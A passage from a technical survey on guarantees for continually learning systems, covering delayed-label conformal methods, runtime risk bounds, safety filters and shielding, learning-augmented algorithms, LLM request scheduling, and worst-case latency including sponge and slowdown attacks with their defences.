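The simplest way to handle late labels is to rotate among separate learners, which also works for regret. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) studies the update α_{t+τ} = α_t + γ(α − err_t), where τ is the delay. Each of the τ separate sequences obeys the bound for immediate labels, so the total number of misses can deviate τ times as far from its target. With τ = 5, the inspection system would need 50,000 rounds instead of 10,000 to guarantee a miss rate within 0.018 of its target. The bank, with 30 million payments waiting for labels, would need about 820 years for the same guarantee.

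A single shared cut-off gives a much better guarantee. Wang and Simeone (2026), in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*, analyse a rule that moves the cut-off by η(loss − α) whenever a label arrives. The loss can be any number from 0 to 1, such as the share of a tumour that a scan reader overlooks. If scores lie between 0 and B and labels arrive at most d rounds late, the average loss over T rounds is within

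B/(ηT) + (d+1)/T

of the target. The delay now adds to the bound instead of multiplying it. With B = 1 and η = 0.005, the bank would need about 4.6 years to guarantee a rate within 0.018. During the first month it has no labels at all, so the guarantee permits any error rate in that time.

Late labels are also less informative. El Halabi and Brandt simulated several kinds of drift and compared the label delay with how long patterns in the forecast errors persisted. The ratio of delay to persistence largely explained how good the intervals were when each error kept a fixed fraction of the previous one, but it explained less when large errors came in bursts or the process switched between hidden regimes. If the bank's fraud patterns last a week, the ratio is more than 4, and the filter would be adjusting to attacks that had already ended.

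Delayed labels cause the most trouble for a quota that must hold at every round. Liu runs d+1 copies of the rule, each with its own quota. For a fixed delay, this preserves all three orders of growth, but every copy must start with nine full sets. At the bank, the sets would rule nothing out for nine months. A better rule could give some smaller sets sooner, but any smaller set might be a miss, so no rule can give them for more than a tenth of payments until the first labels arrive.

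### When the system can follow only a few cases

Following every case until its label arrives may be impractical, as when a hospital can follow up only some of its patients. Wang and Simeone allow at most K open cases at a time. Ryabchenko and colleagues' capacity-limited learners work under the same restriction, but they minimise regret, and doing so doesn't by itself control an error rate.

Like one version of those learners, the method of Wang and Simeone gives each case a random time limit and gives more weight to labels that were less likely to arrive within it. If the set is full or empty, the loss must be 0 or 1 respectively, so the method records it immediately without using one of the K places. For any data and any delays up to d, the expected average loss is within B/(ηT) + (2e+1)(d/T)^(K/(K+1)) of the target, where e is about 2.718. With unlimited capacity, the delay term shrinks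 like d/T, and a capacity of order ln(T/d) matches that rate. If the delays are independent draws from a known distribution, the mean delay can replace the maximum.

Wang and Simeone tested the method on four tasks with simulated delays and averaged the results over 1,000 trials. They compared it with a simple queue that follows only the K most recent cases.

| Task | Target loss | Rounds | Mean and maximum delay | Result |
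|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining tumours in medical images | 0.1 | 2,151 | 32 and 150 | The queue needed 8 places to reach the target; the new method converged faster at K = 1, 2 and 4 |
| Answering open questions | 0.3 | 3,610 | 30 and 100 | The queue needed 16 places and had a loss near 1 with up to 4 |
| Classifying images at a suitable level of detail | 0.02 | 20,000 | 16 and 100 | With 4 places, the new method did about as well as unlimited tracking |
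| Choosing radio beams for a user | 0.2 | 20,000 | 20 and 100 | The new method listed about 7 of 11 beams with 1 place, and about as few as unlimited tracking with 8 |

The method's loss was much lower than its guarantee allows. For the image task with four places, the second term of the bound alone is 0.093, more than four times the target loss. The experiments also show that it is risky to assume delays are independent. In the image task, delays stayed long or short for long stretches. A version designed for independent delays had nearly twice the target loss when those stretches were longest, while the version designed for arbitrary delays stayed close to the target.

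### A risk bound that controls adaptation

Larger sets leave a bad model in use. Drift2Act, the system that Lamaakal and colleagues built around their bound on recent average loss, uses the bound to decide whether the model may answer and adapt at all. At round t it picks n recent cases at random, gets their labels, and calculates

U = (average loss on the n cases) + √(ln(π²n²/(6δ_t)) / (2n)), where δ_t = 6δ/(π²t²).

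The square root is a safety margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of a random sample is likely to fall from the true average. An ordinary margin is valid only for a sample size chosen in advance, but the factor n² makes this bound valid for every sample size at once, so the system can keep requesting labels until the bound is tight enough. The t² inside δ_t makes the bounds hold for every round at once, as in Deng's joint guarantee, with δ as the total failure probability.

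If U is at or below a chosen limit, the system keeps answering and may recalibrate its confidence, adapt the model to recent inputs or request more labels. It chooses among these by weighing the resources each requires against its estimate of the kind of drift. If U is above the limit, the system stops answering automatically and hands cases to a fallback, such as a human reviewer. It then schedules a return to an earlier model or a full retraining.

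Calculating U takes almost no time, which answers the third premise of the incompatibility argument, but the bound requires many labels. With a 20% error limit and δ = 0.05, the system needs at least 371 labels to pass the test at round 1,000, even if the sample contains no errors. If the sample's error rate is 10%, the system needs about 1,630. With fewer, it has to stop a model that is well within the limit.

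Lamaakal and colleagues tested Drift2Act with these settings and labels that arrived 50 rounds late. The first stream consisted of tissue images from a series of hospitals (Camelyon17), the second moved between styles of picture such as sketches and paintings (DomainNet), and the third added artificial drift to a standard set of small photographs. The table gives the number of rounds on which the error rate exceeded 20%, with the total cost in brackets. In the paper's units, adapting the model costs 1, handing cases over costs 0.3, a label costs 0.05 and retraining costs 12.

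| Method | Hospital images | Picture styles | Artificial drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise alarms only | 46 (3.2) | 63 (4.1) | 52 (2.6) |
| Retrain on a schedule | 9 (41.5) | 14 (45.0) | 10 (36.0) |
| Adapt continuously | 3 (58.0) | 6 (64.0) | 4 (52.0) |
| Drift2Act without the risk bound | 7 (18.7) | 11 (22.5) | 8 (16.8) |
| Drift2Act | 0 (24.6) | 1 (29.8) | 0 (21.2) |

The last two rows show the effect of the bound alone. The bound removed nearly all the violations and raised the cost by about a quarter to a third. Part of the drop in violations comes from handing cases over, because the error rate counts only the cases that the system still answers.

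The figures also have two problems. Lamaakal and colleagues define recovery time as the number of rounds from the start of the drift until the error rate is back within the limit. A system with no violations should therefore have a recovery time of zero, but they report 62 rounds for Drift2Act on the hospital images. The costs are surprisingly low. A total of 24.6 would cover 492 labels and nothing else, so the totals probably leave out the labels that the bound itself needs. These results are weak evidence of what the system would cost to run, though the proof of the bound doesn't depend on them.

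## Fixed fallbacks for a learned component

Drift2Act uses a fallback only when its risk bound exceeds the limit. In other designs, the whole guarantee comes from a component that never changes. The proof doesn't depend on how the learned component works, so that component can adapt in any way and on any data.

Safety fallbacks protect a hard constraint by overriding dangerous actions. Performance fallbacks limit how much a bad prediction can add to the total cost.

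### One decision of a safety filter

The Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 paper by Sha, is a long-established safety fallback. It combines a high-performance controller that nobody has verified, a simple controller that engineers have proved safe, and a monitor that switches between them. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the architecture's original purpose was to let engineers test new controllers and update software on safety-critical machines. It has since spread to flight control and spacecraft.

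Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, call a similar design shielding. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes how to generate the shield automatically from a formal statement of what must never happen. "Safety filter" is a more general term. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) divides a safety filter into a fallback policy, a monitor that measures the safety margin, and a rule for intervening.

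Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, use the example of a train that must stop before a fixed point. Suppose it is travelling at 30 metres per second, can accelerate at 0.5 m/s² and brake at 1 m/s², and chooses a new action every second. One decision then works as follows:

1. The learned controller proposes accelerating at 0.5 m/s².
2. The filter calculates the result. After one second, the train will have moved 30.25 metres and reached 30.5 metres per second.
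3. The filter adds the 465.1 metres that the train would need to stop from that speed with full brakes. The total is 495.4 metres.
4. If at least that distance remains, the filter passes the action. If not, it alters or replaces it.

The train accelerates with 600 metres left. With 490 metres left, a filter that replaces actions applies full brakes, while one that alters them reduces the acceleration to 0.33 m/s², the highest value that passes the test.

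After any action that passes the filter, the train can still stop in time, so full braking remains a safe choice at the next decision. Therefore, if the train starts with enough room to stop, it never overruns. This answers the first two premises of the incompatibility argument. The proof is about the filter, a fixed function, and new data can change only what the learned controller proposes.

### Barriers and backup plans

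A filter that applies full brakes at the last moment is safe but gives a rough ride. Control barrier functions, which Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed with cars in mind, can make the intervention gradual. A barrier function b is positive or zero on the states that the engineer wants to stay within. In its simplest form, the filter requires

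db/dt ≥ −αb,

where α is a fixed positive number. The barrier value may fall quickly while it is large, but it must stop falling by the time it reaches zero. At each moment, the filter solves a small optimisation problem, a quadratic program, to find the permitted command closest to the proposed one.

For the train, b can be the distance left minus the braking distance. At 30 m/s with α = 0.75, the filter permits an acceleration of 0.5 m/s² with 510 metres left, 0.25 m/s² with 500, and none with 490, and it requires full braking at 450.

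Many machines have no simple formula for a safe stop. *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) therefore uses a predictive safety filter, which searches at every step for an N-step plan that obeys every limit and ends in a terminal set, where a known controller can keep the machine safe forever. Among such plans, the filter picks the one whose first action is closest to the action the learned component proposed.

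If such a plan exists, the filter carries out only the first action and then plans again. If none exists, the machine follows the last successful plan towards the terminal set, and the terminal controller takes over when that plan ends.

These filters can intervene even when the learned controller would have stayed safe, because they test whether the fallback would work. Suppose a robot is crossing a road and its only fallback is to stop. Model predictive shielding tests one step of the learned controller followed by the fallback. It rejects any step that would leave the robot stopped in front of an approaching truck, even if the robot would have reached the other side in time by continuing. Another filter, gatekeeper, searches for the longest stretch of learned control that ends in a safe stop, so it can approve the whole crossing.

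Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) prove in *Backup-Based Safety Filters* that gatekeeper lets the learned controller act wherever model predictive shielding does. However, gatekeeper has to predict the learned controller's actions over the whole stretch, so the operator must not update that controller while the robot is in the road.

### Three premises of the safety argument

The case for a safety filter depends on three premises:

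1. The fallback is safe from every state the test allows.
2. The model of the environment covers reality.
3. The test finishes in time.

The fallback can fail from an allowed state if the engineer chose the wrong test. Suppose the train's barrier function measured only the distance left. At 30 metres per second with 100 metres left, the function would be positive, but no permitted command could stop the train in time. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, note that the quadratic program may have no solution when safety conditions conflict with the machine's limits. For linear systems with linear safety conditions, they provide checks an engineer can run in advance to confirm that a solution exists throughout a region.

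A fallback can also share a fault with the component it replaces. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that ordinary redundancy is vulnerable to correlated faults, which are common in learned components, and recommends using different algorithms or sensors. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) designs a fallback for when a robot's estimate of its own state becomes unreliable. The fallback uses only measurements that remain reliable, and the method restricts normal operation so that the fallback is always possible.

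*Human-AI Safety* (2024) explains that a weak fallback is still safe if the monitor correctly predicts whether the fallback will succeed. But the filter then has to intervene often. If engineers could prove a braking rate of only 0.5 m/s², the train would need 900 metres to stop from 30 metres per second, not 450. To reduce this problem, *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) proposes switching between several verified controllers and working out the safe region for the current context.

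The second premise is the hardest to establish. If wet rails reduce the train's braking rate from 1 to 0.9 m/s², a train that has just passed the test with no distance to spare overruns by about 52 metres. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* concedes that the designer needs at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe, and argues that this requirement is unavoidable when the permitted actions depend on the environment's state.

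Lai and Seiler (2025) show in *Safety Filter for Robust Disturbance Rejection via Online Optimization* that a small model error can cause an online learner to make a system unstable. They simulate a precision machine whose output has a standard deviation of 1.18 without control. An ordinary controller reduces this to 0.27, and adding an online learner that cancels the remaining disturbance reduces it to 0.065. With a slightly different machine, the ordinary controller works almost as well as before, but the system becomes unstable once the learner is switched on. Their filter limits the size of the learner's coefficients so the system stays stable for every model error up to a stated size. A tighter limit covers larger errors but leaves the learner less freedom to cancel disturbances.

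The machine keeps moving during the calculation. If the brakes act half a second late, the train uses up 15 metres of its margin. The requirements for a safe handover in *Physical AI* (2026) include enough lead time for sensing and switching, and a fallback for when the optimisation fails. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) offers a faster learned approximation of its filter, but the formal guarantee covers only the exact calculation. A stored backup plan helps because the machine can follow it when a new calculation is late. The engineer still has to prove a limit on the time needed to detect the delay and retrieve the plan.

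### Refining the model while the proof still holds

A filter based on a conservative model may greatly limit what the learned controller can achieve. Feng and colleagues therefore update the model while the system runs. They prove safety once, in advance, for every value that certain bounds might take, then substitute better values as measurements arrive. The running system only has to evaluate formulas, so this method avoids the third premise of the incompatibility argument, that each change needs a new proof.

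In one version of the train example, a commanded acceleration of u produces an actual acceleration of θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown. If B is the strongest braking command, the guaranteed braking rate is (lower bound on θ) × B − (upper bound on φ). Suppose B is 1 m/s² and the engineer initially knows only that θ is at least 0.8 and φ is at most 0.1. The guaranteed rate is then 0.7 m/s², and the train needs 643 metres to stop from 30 metres per second. If measurements raise the lower bound on θ to 0.95 and reduce the upper bound on φ to 0.02, the distance falls to 484 metres. Tighter bounds can enlarge the set of permitted actions but never shrink it, much as learning an unknown constraint enlarges a safe set.

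Every statistical estimate has some chance of being wrong, so the operator sets a safety budget, which is the total probability of failure allowed. Each update uses part of it. With a noise level of 0.1 and a permitted failure probability of one in ten million, an estimate from one measurement needs a margin of about 0.52, while an average of 100 measurements needs about 0.052. The whole run is safe with probability at least one minus the budget, and this guarantee still holds after the budget runs out and the bounds stop changing.

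The learned component may choose how many measurements to combine and how much of the budget to use, but it must make both choices without access to the measured values. Otherwise it could keep only the favourable ones. For a similar reason, the system may not reuse a measurement in a later control cycle.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks, one of them in two versions. They compared a learner with no shield, one with a fixed shield and one with the adaptive shield. Neither shielded learner ever crashed. The table gives averages over three runs, and a higher return means better performance.

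| Task | Return: no shield | Return: fixed shield | Return: adaptive shield | Training crashes without a shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train carrying goods over a hill | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 111 |
| Train on varied tracks, irregular slopes and low noise | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 103 |
| Train on varied tracks, regular slopes and high noise | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 94 |
| Robot finding a bridge at night | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 326 |
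| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987 |

On the train and aircraft tasks, the adaptive shield recovered between about half and nearly all of the return that the fixed shield lost. The robot never learned to cross the river with a fixed shield, but with the adaptive shield it learned to approach the river, turn on its lamp and follow the bank until it saw the bridge.

Shielding took up at most about 14% of training time. Of the 32 statements that needed proof, 27 required little or no human help, and an experienced user could prove each of the others in under an hour. The theorem holds only if the environment matches the shield's assumptions, including the form of the equations and the kind of measurement noise. The simulated environments did match, so the absence of crashes is evidence that the implementation works, but it doesn't show that a real railway would satisfy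 the assumptions.

In *From adaptation to estimation*, Topcu and Thorpe apply a similar idea to more complex dynamics. They represent a machine's behaviour as a weighted sum of neural networks, estimate only the weights during operation, and enforce safety for every model consistent with the current estimate.

### Ski rental with a prediction

Algorithms with predictions use a fixed rule to limit how much a learned model can add to the total cost. The usual measure is the competitive ratio, the algorithm's cost divided by the lowest cost possible with full knowledge of the future. The largest value this ratio can take is called the algorithm's consistency when the prediction is right, and its robustness when the prediction may be arbitrarily wrong.

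In the ski-rental problem, skis cost 1 a day to rent or 100 to buy, and the skier doesn't know how long the season will last. An operator faces a similar choice between renting a server and buying one. Without a prediction, the skier can rent for 99 days and buy on day 100. In the worst case, the season ends that day and the skier has paid 199 instead of 100, a ratio of 1.99. No rule without randomness can guarantee a lower ratio.

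A skier who simply trusts a prediction pays the lowest possible cost when it is right. But if the model predicts a short season and the season never ends, the skier rents forever and the ratio has no limit. *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* (2020) describes a rule by Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina with a trust parameter λ between 0 and 1, where a smaller λ means more trust. If the model predicts at least 100 days, the skier buys on day 100λ. Otherwise, the skier buys on day 100/λ. With λ = 0.5, those are days 50 and 200:

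| Prediction | Actual season | Skier pays | Lowest possible cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days or more | 100 days or more | 149 | 100 | 1.49 |
| 100 days or more | 50 days | 149 | 50 | 2.98 |
| Under 100 days | Under 100 days | 1 a day | 1 a day | 1 |
| Under 100 days | 200 days or more | 299 | 100 | 2.99 |

The rule has a consistency of 1 + λ and a robustness of 1 + 1/λ, here 1.5 and 3. With λ = 0.1, they are 1.1 and 11. No deterministic rule can improve one of these figures without worsening the other. With λ = 0.5, a version of the rule in which the skier chooses the purchase day at random lowers the two ratios, measured by expected cost, to about 1.27 and 2.58.

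Predictions are rarely exactly right or completely wrong. *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) gives a bound that also covers small errors. With λ = 0.5 and a season of at least 100 days, the ratio is at most 1.5 plus the error in days divided by 50, and never more than 3. This bound is therefore lower than 2, the ratio achievable without a prediction, only if the prediction is off by less than 25 days.

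Better information about uncertainty can improve average performance. *Algorithms with Calibrated Machine Learning Predictions* (2025) proves an expected ratio of at most 1.8 if the model's predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. This assumption depends on the data, so drift can break it. The trade-off between consistency and robustness still applies in the worst case.

### Control with untrusted predictions

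Li, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness and Consistency in Linear Quadratic Control with Untrusted Predictions*, study a system whose state x follows

x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_t,

where u_t is the controller's action and w_t is a disturbance, such as a gust of wind, which an adversary may choose. The cost adds up squared deviations from the target and squared effort. A learned model predicts the disturbances.

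The controller combines a standard feedback rule, which ignores predictions, with λ times the correction that would be best if the predictions were true. A larger λ means more trust in the predictions. Setting λ = 1 gives the lowest possible cost when the predictions are perfect, but the ratio has no limit when they are wrong. Setting λ = 0 keeps the ratio below a constant but gains nothing from good predictions.

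Li and colleagues also show that good consistency and robustness don't guarantee a useful algorithm. A controller could follow the predictions until the first tiny error and then ignore them permanently. Its consistency is 1, and over a long run its robustness approaches the best possible without predictions. But real predictions nearly always contain small errors, so this controller would almost never benefit from them.

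Their own method adjusts λ in each round to fit past data. In the simplest case, if the predicted disturbances have always been twice as large as the true ones, λ settles near 0.5. The competitive ratio is at most

1 + 2‖H‖ε/(OPT + Cε) + a term for variation over time,

where ε measures the prediction error, OPT is the lowest possible cost, and ‖H‖ and C depend on the machine and the cost weights. As ε grows, the middle term levels off at 2‖H‖/C, so even very bad predictions add only a limited amount. The last term can still be large if the disturbances or predictions change erratically, and the proof requires known dynamics A and B. In simulations of a robot following a path and a charging station for electric cars, the method did nearly as well as the best fixed λ for each level of error.

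### Scheduling language-model requests

A server that runs a large language model processes many requests at once, and each request uses more memory as its answer grows. The server doesn't know how long an answer will be until the answer is finished. *Adaptively Robust LLM Inference Optimization under Prediction Uncertainty* (Chen, Ye and Zhou, 2025) assumes that a learned model predicts a range for each answer's length, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words).

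The cautious scheduler, A_max, reserves enough memory for each request's longest predicted answer. In the paper's example, the memory holds 10 tokens, and five requests each have a one-token prompt and a predicted answer length of between 1 and 4 tokens. A_max reserves 5 tokens per request, so it runs two at a time. If every answer turns out to be one token long, the completion times add up to 9. A scheduler given the true lengths would run all five at once, for a total of 5.

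The alternative, A_min, reserves memory only for the shortest predicted answer, so it also achieves 5 here. If memory runs out, it cancels some requests and restarts them later. The length a cancelled answer had reached becomes its new minimum, and A_min cancels requests with low minimums first because cancelling them loses less work.

The difference grows as predictions become vaguer. Suppose answers have 1 to 100 tokens, prompts are negligible and memory is large. Chen and colleagues' proof then limits A_min's competitive ratio to about 5.2, or 1.5 if only two lengths occur. For A_max, they state a lower bound that would be 550 for this range, but the example in their proof gives at most about 120. Either figure is far worse than A_min's. They also prove that, as memory grows, no scheduler with the same information can beat A_min's worst-case ratio.

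These results assume that all requests arrive together and that a restarted request produces an answer of the same length. The second assumption fails when the model chooses words at random, so the length a cancelled answer had reached is no longer a reliable minimum for the next attempt. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) finds that the lengths of repeated answers to the same request are heavy-tailed, meaning that very long answers are more common than under a bell curve. The paper recommends giving lower priority to requests with a high risk of a long answer, since they can delay the requests behind them.

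### What the two kinds of fallback promise

A safety filter protects every round but doesn't guarantee good performance. If the learned controller kept proposing dangerous actions, the filter would keep the train from overrunning, but it might brake so often that the train never arrived on time. A performance fallback limits how bad total performance can get, but it doesn't protect individual rounds. For example, A_min may cancel one long request many times, because only the sum of the completion times counts.

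The ski-rental bounds assume only that the skier knows the two prices, so no prediction or sequence of data can invalidate them. A safety filter, by contrast, needs a correct model of the environment and an action that is safe in every permitted state. The bank's fraud filter has no action that is safe from classification errors, because blocking a payment may harm a genuine customer and approving it may let a fraud through.

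If an engineer puts a learning controller with a cost guarantee inside a safety filter, the safety guarantee still holds, because its proof covers any action the controller proposes. But the cost guarantee no longer applies once the filter changes an action, because it assumes that the machine carries out the controller's own actions.

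## Answering before the deadline in the worst case

The invented bank has to answer within 50 milliseconds, and a train's safety filter has to finish its test before the brakes must act. Most proofs in earlier sections count rounds and leave out how long each round's calculation takes. A guarantee about time needs a separate proof that covers the program, the hardware and any other work on the same machine.

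Unlike a hard deadline, a percentile target such as "99% of answers within 50 milliseconds" allows a stated share of answers to be late. Tail latency is the response time of the slowest few requests, such as the slowest 1%. A program's worst-case execution time is the longest it can take to run without interruption on particular hardware, across all inputs and starting states of the machine. In lecture slides, Puaut (2017) distinguishes this from the worst-case response time, which also includes interference from other tasks. Engineers have to compare the worst-case response time with the deadline.

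### Why a percentile is not a worst case

The 99% target allows the bank 10,000 late answers a day and doesn't limit how late they are. All 10,000 could come from one outage of about 14 minutes.

Percentiles also get worse when one request depends on many machines. *The Tail at Scale*, an article about Google's web services, gives the example of a server that usually answers in 10 milliseconds but takes more than a second for one request in 100. If a user's request needs answers from 100 such servers, about 37% of requests (0.99^100) avoid a slow server, and the other 63% wait for at least one. Reducing that 63% to 1% would require each server to be slow only about once in 10,000 requests. With 2,000 servers, even that rate would delay 18% of requests. These figures assume that the servers slow down independently.

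The article also describes hedged requests, in which the system sends the same request to a second server if the first hasn't answered after a short delay, then uses whichever answer arrives first. In a test that read 1,000 values from 100 servers, this cut the 99.9th-percentile response time from 1,800 to 74 milliseconds with only 2% more requests. But hedging doesn't guarantee a worst-case response time, because both servers may be slow for the same reason, such as an input that takes a long time to process.

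### Bounding the execution time

No method can find an upper bound on the running time of every program, because it would also have to determine whether any given program ever stops. Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues explain in *The Worst-Case Execution Time Problem* that programmers of hard real-time systems therefore limit every loop and recursion in advance. Most of industry measures some runs and takes the longest time, which usually underestimates the true maximum. Only a static analysis can give a guarantee. It maps the possible paths through the program, uses a model of the processor to bound the time for each piece of code, and finds the longest path. The result is usually higher than the true maximum.

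Modern processors make this analysis difficult. A cache keeps recently used data where the processor can reach it quickly, and a pipeline works on several instructions at once, so the time for one instruction can vary by several orders of magnitude depending on what ran before it. The analysis also can't assume the slowest case for each instruction. On one Motorola processor, finding an instruction in the cache could make the whole program slower, because the processor then had time to predict which branch the program would take. A wrong prediction caused a longer delay than fetching the instruction from memory would have.

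Adaptation complicates timing guarantees less than other kinds of guarantee. An ordinary dense neural network performs the same operations for every input, and training changes its parameters but not those operations. If the time the hardware takes for each operation doesn't depend on the numbers involved, one timing proof covers every later version of the network. The first two premises of the incompatibility argument therefore matter little for timing, provided that updates don't change the network's structure.

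The hardware is a bigger obstacle. Most large networks run on graphics processing units (GPUs), and *RTGPU* (Gheibi-Fetrat, Ahmadi-Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2025) lists three causes of missed deadlines on them: the GPU can't interrupt work it has started, execution times vary, and tasks compete for shared resources. *MultiVic* (2025) proposes a processor designed for predictable timing, because GPUs and other modern accelerators are fast but have unpredictable timing.

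Even on well-controlled hardware, the slowest response can take much longer than the 99th percentile. Chen, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your AI Fast Enough to Run a Fusion Reactor?*, timed networks on the control computers of the DIII-D fusion facility. Running on a processor core, one network that predicts a plasma instability answered within 16 microseconds in 99% of cycles, but its slowest answer took 120 microseconds. No network missed its deadline when it ran alone with real-time priority. Each run lasted only 20 seconds, so these measurements don't establish an upper bound on response time.

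### Training on the same machine

A training step on one example takes roughly three times as much arithmetic as an answer, so learning once from every payment in production would roughly quadruple the bank's computing load.

The effect on response time depends on priorities. Suppose an answer needs 20 milliseconds of processor time, and a training step of 5 milliseconds starts every 20 milliseconds and takes priority. By the standard formula in Puaut's slides, the worst-case response time R satisfies

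R = 20 + 5 × ⌈R/20⌉,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The smallest solution is 30 milliseconds. If the training step takes 15 milliseconds instead, R rises to 80, well past the deadline. If answers take priority, R is 20 milliseconds however long the training takes. It can reach 35 if the machine can't interrupt a training step.

Chen and colleagues tested what happens without such priorities. They ran a network that needed about 0.3 milliseconds of each 1-millisecond cycle on a processor core shared with other busy processes. These were simple loops, but they competed for the core as training jobs would. With one loop running, the network met every deadline. With four, it missed 19,935 of 20,000 deadlines and its median response time was 5.3 seconds, probably because five processes sharing the core equally get 20% each and the network needed about 30%, so its backlog kept growing. Giving the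 network real-time priority eliminated all the misses.

Priorities did not work as well on a shared GPU. When two large networks joined nine smaller ones, the networks with a 1-millisecond cycle missed 8.8% of their deadlines, even with priorities. Merging the networks that ran at the same rate removed the misses, but the fastest group then took 823 microseconds of every cycle. The smallest network in that group had needed only 28 microseconds when it ran alone on the GPU.

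Separate hardware avoids this competition, but the bank would have to pay for a second machine with about three times the capacity of the first. To switch models without a pause, the serving machine also needs enough memory to hold the old and new versions at once. Separation can also cause missed deadlines. When Chen and colleagues moved the small networks off the GPU, the GPU slowed its clock between bursts of work, and one of the large networks missed 112 of 36,000 deadlines. That network had missed none when all the networks shared the GPU.

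If training has to share the serving machines, it delays fewer requests when all the machines train at the same time. Suppose 100 servers each spend 1% of their time training, and every request needs all of them. Training delays 63% of requests if the servers train at random times, but only about 1% if they train together. *The Tail at Scale* recommends synchronising background work for this reason.

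### Inputs that slow a model down

Many newer models do less computation on easy inputs, so the average amount is well below the maximum. Early-exit networks stop after a few layers if an early prediction has a high enough confidence score. Object detectors compare as many candidate objects as they find, and language models generate text until they produce an end marker. An attacker can choose inputs that remove these savings.

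*Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, 2020) introduced inputs designed to increase a network's energy use, and reported increases by a factor of 10 to 200. According to *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), one such input increased a commercial translation service's response time from about a millisecond to several seconds.

Training data can have a similar effect. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attacker who controls only a few model updates can increase the energy and time needed to process all later inputs. The attack almost cancelled the benefit of hardware accelerators. A system that keeps learning may therefore become slower after an update, even if an earlier version passed its speed tests.

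More recent attacks cover a wider range of systems. Gu, Gao and colleagues report in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) that a single harmless-looking prompt has made a language model produce tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. Groundswell, an attack on object detectors, raised the number of candidates from 101 to about 19,000 and total latency from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds.

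An attack can slow one stage much more than it slows the whole system. If the stage normally takes a share f of the total time, and an attack slows it by a factor A, the total time grows by a factor of 1 + f(A − 1). Suppose the bank's filter usually answers in 20 milliseconds and the attacked stage takes 10% of that. The attacker has to slow the stage by a factor of more than 16 to make the filter miss its 50-millisecond deadline. If the stage takes half the time, a factor just over 4 is enough. SlowTrack, an attack on a vehicle's object tracker, slowed the tracking stage by a factor of about 454 on average but the whole camera system by a factor of 28.

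A hard deadline has to hold even for inputs that nobody has discovered yet, so it isn't enough that some published attacks may be hard to use in practice. Gu and colleagues cite an independent evaluation in which four attacks on detectors failed when the target was a different version or size of the same model. Most studies search for slow inputs without proving that they have found the slowest one, so the slowdowns they measure are only lower bounds on the worst case.

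### Limiting the work

The most direct remedy is to cap the amount of computation the system can do. Gu and colleagues emphasise that the cap has to apply before the expensive step. If a detector compares every pair of candidates, 19,000 candidates need about 180 million comparisons. Admitting only 1,000 candidates reduces this to about 500,000, but keeping only the best 10 results afterwards saves no comparisons. In a language model, a cap on output tokens limits the work of generating text but not of reading the prompt, and an instruction to be brief caps neither.

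A budget guarantees a maximum number of operations. To guarantee a response time, engineers also need a bound on the time per operation, and the maximum times for all stages must add up to less than the deadline. TrackShield, a defence against SlowTrack, used caps and pruning to cut tracking time under attack from 140 to 6 milliseconds. But in a tracker that also had to recognise each object again, that step still took almost 11 seconds because it ran before the caps applied and so had no limit. Caps may also make a detector discard real objects in a crowded scene, even when there is no attack.

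An anytime algorithm produces a usable answer early and improves it until time runs out. The bank could calculate a simple score in 2 milliseconds, then run a small network and then a large one, and send the latest finished answer after 45 milliseconds. The timing proof needs to cover only the simple score and the sending of the answer, as long as the networks can't block the sending. The proof doesn't guarantee a good answer, because an attacker who slows the networks forces the bank to rely on the simple score. Google's search engine does something similar without a formal guarantee, sometimes returning slightly incomplete results when enough of its servers have answered.

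A burst of requests can cause missed deadlines even if each answer takes a bounded time. If one machine needs 20 milliseconds per payment and three arrive together, the third answer is ready after 60. Admission control would limit the machine to two payments at once, which guarantees an answer within 40 milliseconds for both. The third would have to go to another machine or be decided immediately by a simple rule. The schedulers for language models in the previous section don't protect individual requests in this way.

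Admission control may turn away many genuine users during an attack. Gu and colleagues describe a test in which an attacker flooded a system with requests from many false identities. A limit on total admissions cut the 99th percentile response time for genuine requests from 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds. But for genuine users who had not logged in, it also raised the share of requests refused from 2.8% to 52.1%.

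### When the update is late

A system can keep serving the last approved model until a new one is ready, so meeting the deadline for answers doesn't depend on how long training or approval takes. This addresses the third premise of the incompatibility argument, that each new proof takes too long.

Control engineers use the same approach for late commands. In *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*, Xu, Ganguli and colleagues describe a "hold" policy, which repeats the last command when a new one misses its deadline, and weakly hard constraints, which limit the pattern of misses. For example, a task may have to meet at least m of every k consecutive deadlines, or miss no more than a set number in a row. If the bank updates its filter every night and never misses more than three updates in a row, the model in use is at most four days old, and its newest labels may be for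 payments made 34 days ago.

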